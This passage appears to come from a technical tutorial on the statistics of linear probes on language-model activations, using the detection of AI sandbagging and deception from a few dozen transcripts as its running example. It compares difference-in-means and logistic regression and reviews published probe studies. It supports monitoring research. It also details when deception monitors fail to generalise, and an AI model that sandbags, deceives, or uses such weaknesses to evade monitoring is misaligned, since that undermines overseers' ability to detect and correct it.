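Fan and Fan (2008) studied this build-up of errors in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, with tumour classification in mind, where researchers may have thousands of gene measurements from only tens of patients. They analysed a classifier that works like difference-in-means on standardised data, and proved that it can do no better than guessing even when the true means would separate the classes perfectly. In their worst case, performance depends on the squared distance between the means multiplied by √(n/d), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions,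 so the distance matters a great deal. If the means in the sandbagging example were 8 standard deviations apart, 40 transcripts would give an expected AUC of 0.98.

Their remedy is to keep only the dimensions on which the classes differ most clearly. This works if the difference is concentrated in a few dimensions, but for a behaviour it may be spread thinly across many dimensions of the residual stream.

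### Collecting more transcripts

More data reduces the noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) gives the rate for a common setup in which the set of concept examples is fixed and the set of random examples grows. The variance due to the random examples falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the noise from the fixed concept set remains.

This matters for behavioural probes because negatives are often much easier to collect. Suppose the researcher keeps the 20 sandbagging transcripts and increases the honest ones from 20 to 2,000. The factor (1/n₊ + 1/n₋) falls only from 0.1 to 0.0505, and the expected AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.78. With 100 transcripts in each class, the expected AUC would be 0.87, using about a tenth as many transcripts in total. Near-duplicates help less than these figures suggest, because the formula assumes that transcripts are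 independent. If the 20 positives consist of five questions in four versions each, the noise will probably be larger.

Unequal class sizes also make the halfway threshold favour the larger class. This threshold assigns each new example to the class with the nearer average, a rule that Watanabe, Hyodo and colleagues (2014) analysed in *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule*. The average of the smaller class contains more noise, which places it farther from new examples of either class.

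With 20 positives, 40 negatives and 4,096 unit-variance dimensions, this bias is more than six times the size of the signal. The probe would have an AUC of about 0.74, but the halfway threshold would detect only about 1% of new sandbagging transcripts. Watanabe and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts an estimate of the bias. The researcher can also set the threshold from held-out scores, or use classes of equal size, which removes the bias.

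### How many dimensions real activations use

The expected AUC of 0.71 applies when activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. If they varied in only 100, each with variance 1, and the class means were still 4 standard deviations apart in those dimensions, the squared length of the error would be 10 instead of 409.6. The fitted direction would have a cosine of 4/√26 = 0.78 with the true one, and the expected AUC would be 0.99. The table below compares the two cases for different numbers of transcripts.

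| Transcripts per class | Cosine, 4,096 dimensions | Expected AUC, 4,096 dimensions | Cosine, 100 dimensions | Expected AUC, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.708 | 0.78 | 0.987 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.874 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.977 | 0.99 | 0.997 |

The *participation ratio*, (trace Σ)²/trace(Σ²), is a standard measure of how many dimensions a set of activations uses. It equals the full number of dimensions when all have the same variance and vary independently, and 1 when a single direction carries all the variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it on Wikipedia text for six language models. At the final layer, it was 19 out of 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B, 23 and 31 in two smaller Qwen models, 113 out of 512 in Pythia-70m, and between 1 and 2 in two versions of GPT-2. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, it was close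 to 1.

Other measurements of the participation ratio are also low. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, and found participation ratios of roughly ten in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. In the parts of the residual stream it examines, the participation ratio does not rise with the model's width.

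By this measure, real activations resemble the 100-dimensional case far more than the 4,096-dimensional one. But a low participation ratio helps only if the classes differ along directions with a good share of the variance. Suppose we add one more dimension to the 100 unit-variance ones, with a standard deviation of 10 and the same mean in both classes. The participation ratio falls to about 4. The typical error in the extra dimension's estimated weight is 3.2, which, multiplied by the standard deviation of 10, adds noise of about 32 to each score. The average gap between the classes' scores is still only 16. Averaged over many possible sets of 40 transcripts, the AUC falls from 0.99 to about 0.73.

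The general formula shows why. Watanabe and colleagues' analysis of error rates implies that, for Gaussian classes,

expected AUC ≈ Φ( |δ|² / √(2[δᵀΣδ + trace(Σ²)(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)]) )

Because trace(Σ²) adds up squared variances, a dimension with 100 times the usual variance contributes 10,000 times as much. (The approximation needs many dimensions to share the noise. When one dominates, as in this example, the result varies widely from one set of transcripts to another.)

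Quemy's experiments give some reason to worry about this case. In the smallest GPT-2, nudging the final activations along the eight directions with the most variance moved the next-token predictions about a fifth as much as nudging them along random directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 723 directions were needed to account for 90% of the final layer's variance, despite the participation ratio of 19, so much of the activity lies in a long tail of lower-variance directions. A behaviour could well be represented in that tail. However, Quemy studied next-token prediction and measured variance across individual tokens. The variance among transcripts with the same label may be distributed differently, especially after averaging over tokens.

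A researcher therefore cannot tell from the width of the model whether 40 transcripts are enough, and should examine the data at the chosen layer. Standardising helps if a few coordinates dominate the variance, but not if the dominant direction is a mixture of many coordinates. Watanabe and colleagues estimate the true squared distance between the class means by subtracting the expected contribution from noise, calculated from the variance within each class, from the squared length of the fitted difference. In the 4,096-dimensional example this gives 425.6 − 409.6 = 16 on average, with a standard error of about 9.5. With 100 dimensions the estimate also averages 16, but the standard error is about 3.

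## Logistic regression: separable data, the ridge penalty and correlated features

Difference-in-means ignores how the dimensions of an activation vary together. Logistic regression can take this into account, because it fits all the weights jointly to predict the labels. But with 40 transcripts and 4,096 dimensions, it can fit any labels perfectly, so the direction it finds depends heavily on how strongly the researcher penalizes large weights.

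### The loss and the gradient step

Logistic regression treats the sigmoid of each score, p, as the predicted probability that the transcript is positive. If y is +1 for a positive transcript and −1 for a negative one, the loss for that transcript is

loss = log(1 + e^(−y × score))

A sandbagging transcript with a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.47. An honest transcript with the same score has a loss of 0.97, because its score has the wrong sign. The fitted probe is the one with the lowest average loss.

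The simplest way to find it is gradient descent, which starts from zero weights and repeats two small updates:

w ← w + η × average of (t − p)x

b ← b + η × average of (t − p)

Here t is 1 for positive transcripts and 0 for negative ones, and η is the step size. Each transcript affects the update in proportion to its error, t − p.

At the start, every p is 0.5. If the classes are the same size, the first step changes the weights by η(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋)/4, which is in the difference-in-means direction. Later steps go in other directions because the errors are no longer equal in size. In the two-dimensional example with six transcripts, a first step with η = 1 gives weights of (0.5, 0.25). The sandbagging transcript at (5, 2) then has p = 0.95, an error of 0.05. The honest transcript at (3, 1) has p = 0.85, an error of −0.85, so it has far more influence on the second step.

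### Why any labelling of 40 transcripts is separable

No probe can classify those six transcripts perfectly, because one sandbagging and one honest transcript share the activation (3, 1). In 4,096 dimensions the problem is the reverse. Suppose the researcher puts the 40 activations into a matrix X, one row per transcript, and the labels (+1 or −1) into a column y. A probe that gives every positive a score of exactly +1 and every negative exactly −1 must satisfy Xw = y. That is 40 equations in 4,096 unknowns. As long as no row of X is a weighted sum of the others, one solution is

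w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This works for any labels, including shuffled ones, so the AUC on the training transcripts is always 1.0. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses the same solution to explain why data with far more dimensions than examples are almost certain to be linearly separable.

Far fewer dimensions would be enough. A theorem by Thomas Cover gives the chance that a flat boundary can separate points labelled by coin flips. For 40 points in general position, that chance is 50% in 19 dimensions, 95% in 24, over 99.9% in 30 and 100% in 39. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) cites the theorem for the rule of thumb that separation becomes likely once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples.

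Even when the participation ratio is low and most of the variance lies in ten directions, tiny variations in the other directions are enough to separate the transcripts, although the probe needs large weights to use them.

### Weights that grow without limit

On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. Once every transcript is on the correct side of the boundary, doubling all the weights and the offset lowers the loss. A positive transcript with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.127, which falls to 0.018 at a score of 4 and 0.0003 at a score of 8. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound.

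Under gradient descent, the direction of the weights still converges to that of the *maximum-margin separator*, the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. As the scores grow, each transcript's error shrinks roughly as e^(−y × score), so the transcripts nearest the boundary soon have much larger errors than the rest and determine the direction of every further step.

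Suppose the positives are at (1, 0) and (5, 4) and the negatives at (−1, 0) and (−5, −4). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), because only the two inner points matter. Difference-in-means uses all four points and gives (6, 4), which is 34 degrees away.

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss is proportional to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance to that direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. An unpenalised probe therefore depends on when the software stops. It also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues' result is specific to gradient descent, and they note that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different direction.

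In very high dimensions, the maximum-margin direction can be close to difference-in-means. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) proves that, under suitable conditions, every training example lies at exactly the minimum distance from the boundary. The separator is then the solution w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y given above. If activations vary equally and independently in all 4,096 dimensions, the rows of X are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so XXᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and w is roughly proportional to Xᵀy. With two classes of 20, Xᵀy is 20 times the difference in means, and the cosine between w and the difference in means would be about 0.995.

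Logistic regression would therefore be affected by the same sampling noise in that example, and its expected AUC would also be about 0.71. The two methods can differ substantially only when activations vary more along some directions than others, as real activations do.

### The ridge penalty and its strong limit

The usual way to stop the weights from growing is to add a *ridge penalty*, a cost proportional to their squared length. The probe then minimises

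average loss + (λ/2)|w|²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The offset normally carries no penalty. For any λ above zero, the best weights are finite as long as both classes are present.

As λ approaches zero, the direction of the best weights approaches the maximum-margin separator, a result by Rosset and colleagues that Soudry and colleagues cite. What happens at the other extreme follows from setting the gradient to zero:

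λw = average of (t − p)x

A very large λ forces the weights towards zero, so all transcripts get nearly the same score and the same p. The offset is free to adjust until the average p equals the share of positives, π, and so every p approaches π. Each positive then has an error of 1 − π, and each negative an error of −π. Positives make up a share π of the average and negatives a share 1 − π, which gives

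λw → π(1 − π)μ̂₊ − π(1 − π)μ̂₋

w → π(1 − π)(μ̂₊ − μ̂₋)/λ

With 20 transcripts per class, π(1 − π) is 0.25. The weights are tiny, but their direction is exactly that of difference-in-means, and the AUC depends only on the direction. Varying λ therefore moves the probe along a path between difference-in-means and the maximum-margin separator.

The limit applies in whichever coordinates the researcher penalises. If the researcher first divides each dimension by its standard deviation s_j, the probe's weights on the standardised values are proportional to δ̂_j/s_j, where δ̂_j is the difference between the raw class averages. Converting these to weights on the raw activations requires dividing by s_j again, which gives δ̂_j/s_j². A strong penalty on standardised activations therefore gives less weight to high-variance dimensions.

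### What scikit-learn's default does with 40 transcripts

Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, has a setting called C instead of λ. It minimises

C × sum of the losses + ½|w|²

Dividing by Cn, where n is the number of training transcripts, turns this into the earlier formula with

λ = 1/(Cn)

A larger C therefore means a weaker penalty. The default is C = 1, so λ is 0.025 for 40 transcripts and 0.031 for the 32 training transcripts in each round of five-fold cross-validation. When a paper reports λ, the equivalent C depends on whether its loss is a sum or an average. A λ of 10 means C = 0.1 if the loss is a sum, but C = 0.0025 if it is an average over 40 transcripts.

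The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 has the same effect as multiplying C by 100, because the same scores then need weights only a tenth as large.

The default penalty, C = 1, is weak for standardised activations with 4,096 independent dimensions. The weights equal C times the sum of (t − p)x over the transcripts, where t is the label (0 or 1), p is the predicted probability of a positive label and x is the activation vector. Since the activations are nearly perpendicular and have a squared length of about 4,096, a positive transcript's score is roughly 4,096 × (1 − p). p is also the sigmoid of the score, which gives a score of about 6.5. The probe would therefore give each training transcript a probability of about 99.8% of having its assigned label, even with shuffled labels. Lowering that probability to 55%, near the difference-in-means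 limit, would require a C of about 0.0001.

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare a fixed penalty of λ = 1/n, equivalent to C = 1, with one chosen on held-out data for each model, layer and concept. The tuned probes were more accurate on average. With only 40 transcripts, however, choosing λ can bias the reported score.

### How λ affects accuracy and stability

In some idealised cases, the strongest penalty is best. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) analyses two Gaussian classes whose noise is spread over many directions, with none dominating. Its bound on the error falls as the penalty grows, and the bound's limit matches that of an averaging rule, which is difference-in-means when the classes are of equal size. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) finds that averaging is asymptotically as accurate as any possible method when the classes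 are of equal size and their means are perpendicular and equally long.

These results depend on the noise distribution. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) studies data in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and finds that the best penalty is finite even when the classes are of equal size.

Gao and colleagues study a different model, in which a single Gaussian cloud generates the activations and a hidden "true" direction determines the probability of each label. They let the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together at a fixed ratio. The fitted weights then split into a part of length α along the true direction and a part of length σ perpendicular to it, and for any given λ both lengths settle at predictable values. The cosine between the fitted and the true direction is

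c = α/√(α² + σ²)

and two probes fitted on independent samples have a cosine of about c² with each other. The difference-in-means probe with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions had a cosine of 0.19 with the true direction, so two sets of 40 transcripts would give directions with a cosine of only 0.04. With 100 dimensions, the cosine would rise from 0.04 to about 0.6.

In this model, accuracy also depends on λ only through the ratio α/σ, and it rises with that ratio. The penalty that gives the most accurate probe therefore also gives the most reproducible direction. On real activations, Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and stability, with difference-in-means on average more stable than their tuned probes but less accurate. The model may not predict this because it assumes uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance.

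Their measure of stability also needs care when there are few examples. They refitted each probe after dropping a random 20% of the data and compared the directions. Any two of these fits share about 80% of their examples, so they also share much of their noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, two difference-in-means directions fitted on random subsets of 32 from the same 40 transcripts would have a cosine of about 0.81, compared with 0.03 for two independent sets of 32.

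With few examples, the loss function matters much less than the penalty. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Ridge-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization in High Dimensions*, derived the best performance that any convex loss with a ridge penalty can reach, again for uncorrelated Gaussian features. When the labels depended moderately on the features, least squares with a well-tuned penalty came within 0.3% of this limit on their measure of error. When the dependence was ten times as strong, the gap was large with plenty of data but under 2% with half as many examples as dimensions.

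### What logistic regression gains from correlated features

Suppose the class means differ by δ = (1, 0) and, within each class, both dimensions have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second dimension has the same mean in both classes, so difference-in-means gives it no weight, and its AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76 even with unlimited data.

But the second dimension contains information about the noise in the first. If a transcript is 2 above average on the second dimension, its noise on the first is probably high too, by about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Weights of (1, −0.8) subtract this prediction from the first dimension. The difference between the classes is still 1, but the variance of the scores within a class falls to

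1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

so the AUC rises to Φ(1/√0.72) = 0.88. Standardising would not have helped, since both dimensions already have a standard deviation of 1.

These weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the direction used in *linear discriminant analysis*, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the log odds that a transcript is positive equal (Σ⁻¹δ)·x plus a constant. Logistic regression fits log odds of this form, so with enough data and a weak penalty it finds the same direction without computing Σ.

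Marks and Tegmark recommend the same correction for their difference-in-means probes, but only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In the example, the corrected weights (1, −0.8) would do worse than difference-in-means if the correlation disappeared in deployment, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.76. If the correlation reversed to −0.8, their AUC would fall to 0.66. The correction helps in this example only while the correlation stays above 0.4. A correlation between sandbagging-related activity and question topic, for example, could easily change with a new set of questions.

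### Why 40 transcripts are too few to estimate the correction

Forty transcripts are enough to estimate a single correlation of 0.8, with a typical error of about 0.06. But a covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Even if all the dimensions were independent, more than 80,000 pairs would show correlations beyond ±0.4 by chance, and the correction would adjust for shared noise that these pairs do not have.

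After the researcher subtracts the two class averages, the 40 activations vary in at most 38 directions. The sample is too small to show any noise in the other 4,058, so their estimated variance is exactly zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

The problem begins with far fewer dimensions. Suppose the best possible AUC is 0.88, as in the correlation example, and the researcher knows the exact difference in means and estimates only the covariance. With 40 transcripts and 19 dimensions, errors in the estimated covariance would reduce the expected AUC to about 0.80. With 38 dimensions, the most for which the estimate still has an inverse, the expected AUC would be about 0.6.

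One response is to ignore correlations. Bickel and Levina (2004) showed that Fisher's method can do no better than guessing when the dimensions far outnumber the examples, while a rule that treats the dimensions as independent can still work well. Ng and Jordan (2001) found a similar result when they compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that assumes the dimensions are independent within each class. Logistic regression is at least as accurate with unlimited data, but the number of examples it needs to get close to its best accuracy may grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. For naive Bayes, it may grow only with the logarithm of the number of dimensions.

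A ridge penalty allows intermediate choices. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, analyse a regularised discriminant analysis that becomes Fisher's method as the penalty goes to zero and naive Bayes as it goes to infinity. They assume that many dimensions each contribute a small random amount to the difference between the classes, which is plausible for a behaviour represented weakly across many dimensions of the residual stream. A mild penalty performed very well in several settings.

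How well the regularised method does depends on all the variances and correlations. Dobriban and Wager compared two covariance structures with a similar ratio of largest to smallest variance. The best possible classifier had a 1% error rate under both, but the regularised method did far worse under one than the other. They also found that the angle between the fitted and the best direction does not shrink to zero even as the difference between the classes becomes very large. A stronger behavioural signal therefore doesn't remove the need to estimate the covariance.

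### Restricting the probe to a few principal components

Another way to reduce the number of parameters to estimate is to keep only a few *principal components* of the activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

The activations from 40 transcripts have at most 39 principal components with nonzero variance, and a ridge-penalised probe fitted on all 39 is identical to one fitted on the full activations. A probe fitted on only the first ten could separate random labels about once in 600 attempts. A ridge penalty has a similar but more gradual effect, because it shrinks the weights of low-variance components the most. In the least-squares version, a component with variance v keeps a share v/(v + λ) of its unpenalised weight. With λ = 1, a component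 with a variance of 10 keeps 91%, and one with a variance of 0.1 keeps 9%.

Both approaches assume that the behaviour affects the high-variance components. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, an ICML workshop paper. They trained logistic-regression probes on role-played deception. With the full activations, the probes had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a sandbagging dataset.

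They then took the first 100 components of the role-play data and added them to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the component that most improved the AUC on the target dataset. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Although the weights still came from role-play alone, the AUC rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.832 on sandbagging. Using the same number of highest-variance components instead worked just as well on the easier insider-trading dataset but much worse on the two harder datasets.

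A researcher with 40 transcripts could not copy this search, because it uses labelled examples of the behaviour the probe is supposed to detect, so Yoo and Skapars treat its results as an upper bound. They also had a language model read the transcripts at the two extremes of each component and rate how well the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. The 19 highest-rated components gave an AUC of 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. These results come from one layer of one model and a single training dataset, but they suggest that keeping the top components by variance is a poor default for a probe that has to work on new kinds of deception.

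### Weights that extract a signal and the pattern it makes

In the correlation example, the best probe gives the second dimension a weight of −0.8, even though sandbagging does not affect it. Someone who assumed the weights show how the model represents sandbagging would wrongly conclude that sandbagging lowers the value of that dimension.

Haufe and colleagues described this mistake in brain imaging in 2014. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies their distinction to language models, using the word *filter* for the weights that best extract a signal and *pattern* for the way activations move when the signal changes. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the corresponding pattern. In the example, the product of Σ and (1, −0.8) is

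(1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0)

which has the same direction as δ. For binary labels, the pattern is simply the difference in means, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) also notes for a method used on image classifiers.

The gap between a probe's filter (its weights) and its pattern can be large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured it for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between filter and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference in means, but this is weak evidence that the pattern is correct, because for a least-squares probe without a penalty the two would agree exactly on the training data algebraically.

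The patterns were also more stable than the weights. For each probe, the paper compared the five versions from cross-validation and took the cosine similarity of the least similar pair. The median was 0.99 for the patterns and 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights. These figures, too, come from overlapping training sets, so they overstate how well either would reproduce on new transcripts.

A researcher who only wants to flag sandbagging needs a filter, and should use the covariance if there is enough data to estimate it. A researcher who wants to steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, or to know how sandbagging changes them, needs the pattern.

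## What the measured comparisons of the two methods show

In published comparisons of detection, difference-in-means and logistic regression usually score within a few points of each other, and neither is clearly better. Tuning the ridge penalty often changes the score more than switching methods does. Difference-in-means does better for steering. But most of these tests used far more than 40 examples, and all of them probed for properties such as truth or topic rather than a behaviour such as sandbagging.

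### The tests and their scores

Marks and Tegmark made one of the earliest comparisons in their work on truth directions. They fitted both kinds of probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and tested whether the probes could tell true statements from false ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. They then tested whether probes fitted on Alice's prompts could still identify the truth on Bob's.

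Two later comparisons cover a wider range of properties. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and scored probes on detection and steering. Gao and colleagues compared probes on six models and six datasets of human-written text, covering properties such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech.

| Source | Models | Test | Training examples | Metric | Difference-in-means | Logistic regression |
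|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 7B | Truth, mostly on new datasets | Up to about 3,200 for factual statements | Accuracy | Lower | Higher |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 13B and 70B | Same | Same | Accuracy | Similar | Similar |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 13B | Changing the model's true/false verdict | Same | Causal effect (1 = full reversal) | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 70B | Same | Same | Causal effect | 0.83 | 0.79 |
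| Mallen and colleagues | Eight models, 410M to 12B | Truthful to untruthful prompts | Up to 4,000 | Share of AUC gap recovered | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mallen and colleagues | Same | Easy truthful to hard untruthful prompts | Up to 4,000 | Share of AUC gap recovered | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Detecting 500 concepts | 144 per concept | AUC | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Wu and colleagues | Same | Steering towards the concepts | 144 per concept | Judge's score, 0 to 2 | 0.239 | 0.098 |
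| Gao and colleagues | Six models, 3B to 70B | Six datasets, held-out text | 64% of each dataset, then 80% for a final refit | Accuracy at the best layer | 82.7% | 83.6% untuned, 86.6% tuned |

The causal effects in the table are averages over four training sets of factual statements and over edits from false to true and from true to false.

### Detection on data like the training data

Wu and colleagues found almost no difference in detection. The average AUCs were 0.942 for difference-in-means and 0.940 for the logistic probe, and the difference was not significant in a paired test. However, the better method could change from layer to layer, so testing only one layer could be misleading. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, difference-in-means scored 0.955 against the logistic probe's 0.933 at layer 20, but 0.921 against 0.942 at layer 31.

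Difference-in-means did somewhat better when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, which combines the share of positive texts that a probe flags with the share of flagged texts that are positive. The average F1 over the four model-layer combinations was about 0.75 for difference-in-means and 0.69 for the logistic probe. They chose each threshold to maximise F1, so a threshold set in advance would probably give lower scores.

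These results show how well the probes detect content that is visible in the text. A classifier using only word counts had an average AUC of 0.914, not far below that of either probe. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, so a probe could also have used differences in style. The evaluation partly guarded against this by including difficult negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense.

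Gao and colleagues found larger differences, mostly from tuning the penalty. At the best layer, logistic regression with an untuned penalty was on average 0.9 points more accurate than difference-in-means. Tuning the penalty on held-out data increased that lead to 4.0 points. The tuned probe beat difference-in-means in 34 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 22 for the untuned probe.

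The untuned probe was slightly more accurate than difference-in-means on average, but it usually lost on the hardest datasets. On the three datasets where the tuned probe was most accurate, averaging about 93% or more, the untuned probe beat difference-in-means in 17 of 18 comparisons. On the two hardest datasets, where the tuned probe averaged 73% and 76%, difference-in-means won 10 of 12. A likely reason is that a weak penalty lets logistic regression fit noise in the training labels, which reduces accuracy more when the labels are hard to predict. If so, difference-in-means has an advantage over a weakly penalised probe when the signal for a behaviour is weak.

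A ridge penalty can bring logistic regression close to either difference-in-means or a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes. A score for "logistic regression" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the penalty. This affects comparisons such as the one in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which groups difference-in-means and support vector machines as geometric methods and treats logistic regression as a statistical one.

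Part of the four-point gap may not come from the penalty. Gao and colleagues standardised the activations for logistic regression but used raw activations for difference-in-means. They also measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold. Logistic regression fitted its threshold to the labels, whereas difference-in-means used the point halfway between the class averages. The halfway point can be a poor threshold even when the direction is good, for example if one class varies much more than the other. Wu and colleagues' AUCs do not depend on a threshold, which may be one reason they found no gap.

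The gap between the methods also depended on the layer. Difference-in-means trailed the tuned probe by 4.0 points at the best layer and by 7.2 points averaged over all layers. A researcher who fixes the layer in advance and chooses badly might therefore lose more accuracy with difference-in-means than with the tuned probe.

### Detection on new kinds of data

Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on one type of statement and tested it on others, such as translations or claims about companies. Difference-in-means generalised about as well as logistic regression on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, but worse on the 7-billion-parameter model. They used plain difference-in-means for these tests and applied the covariance-corrected version only to held-out statements from the training dataset.

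Adding opposite statements to the training set, such as "x is smaller than y" alongside "x is larger than y", generally improved both methods' performance on other datasets. Features of the text that happen to correlate with truth in one set can then cancel out. But difference-in-means did poorly on the 70-billion-parameter model after training on statements about cities and their negations, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

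Mallen and colleagues studied a shift that is closer to sandbagging, because the model gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly in another context. In their addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. A model following this rule would accept 24 + 35 = 69 when the prompt mentions Bob, and 24 + 35 = 59 when it mentions Alice. The probe has to identify the correct answer in both cases.

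They report results as the share of a gap between two AUCs. At the bottom of the gap is a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and at the top is one trained to predict correct answers in Alice's prompts. For the hardest test, the two AUCs were 0.53 and 0.87. A probe that recovers 0.69 of this gap has an AUC of

0.53 + 0.69 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.765

In one test, the probes were fitted on easy questions with Alice's name and tested on hard questions with Bob's. Difference-in-means recovered 0.69 and logistic regression 0.68, so their AUCs differed by about 0.003.

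When only the name changed in the data, logistic regression did better, recovering 0.81 of the gap compared with 0.76 for difference-in-means. Difference-in-means generalised better when only the difficulty changed, and the two methods were nearly tied when both changed.

The type of question also made a difference in the combined test. Difference-in-means did better on all five arithmetic datasets, recovering an average of 0.72 compared with 0.64. Logistic regression did better on questions about geography, science, sentiment and logical implication, with an average of 0.75 compared with 0.64. (These averages leave out two datasets on which the top and bottom AUCs were so close that the shares mean little.)

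The first version of the paper concluded that difference-in-means generalised best. In the later version, which uses 12 datasets, logistic regression on *contrast pairs* scored highest. To make a contrast pair, the researcher adds a true answer to one copy of the prompt and a false answer to another, then gives the probe the activations from both. Logistic regression recovered 0.75 of the gap on these pairs, and difference-in-means recovered 0.72. The ranking can easily depend on the choice of datasets, since a study limited to the five arithmetic tasks would have ranked difference-in-means ahead on ordinary prompts.

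The prompt format and how the model was trained also affected how the two methods compared. On Mistral 7B with the usual prompts, difference-in-means recovered 0.74 of the gap and logistic regression recovered 0.63. When every prompt ended with the same question about whether a statement was correct, difference-in-means had a larger lead, 0.78 to 0.57. But when Mallen and colleagues updated all of their models' weights during training, instead of a small set of added weights, logistic regression led by 0.63 to 0.57 on average.

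A high score on familiar data did not reliably identify the probe that would generalise best. Difference-in-means had relatively low AUCs on easy questions with Alice's name, but did well on hard questions with Bob's. A researcher who chose logistic regression for its higher cross-validated AUC might therefore gain nothing on a new kind of sandbagging.

### Steering and causal effect

The case for difference-in-means is stronger when the aim is to change the model's output. Marks and Tegmark added or subtracted each probe direction while the model judged whether a Spanish word had the stated English meaning. An effect of 0 meant that the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 meant that the model treated false statements as true with the confidence it normally gave to true ones, or the reverse.

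On the 13-billion-parameter model, difference-in-means had an average effect of 0.72, compared with 0.24 for logistic regression. The gap was much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter model, where the averages were 0.83 and 0.79. There, difference-in-means was still better at making the model treat false statements as true, but two of its four directions did worse than logistic regression at making it treat true statements as false.

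Some of that advantage may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For difference-in-means, this adds the whole difference between the two averages, δ̂. For a logistic-regression probe with weights w, it adds only the part of δ̂ that lies along w. The length of that edit is

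|δ̂| × cos φ

where φ is the angle between w and δ̂. Unless the two directions are the same, the logistic-regression edit is always shorter.

In the earlier example with correlated dimensions, δ was (1, 0) and the best weights for detection were (1, −0.8). The corresponding edit would be (0.61, −0.49), which is 78% as long as δ. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.3, the edit would be 30% as long as δ. The shorter edit could change the output less even if the model were equally sensitive to both directions.

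Mallen and colleagues also found that difference-in-means directions had much more effect on their models' answers. They used a different edit, which reflects each activation to the other side of the average:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·u]u

Here h is the activation, μ the average activation and u the probe direction scaled to length 1. With two classes of equal size, this moves each class average by |δ| cos φ, so difference-in-means again makes the largest change.

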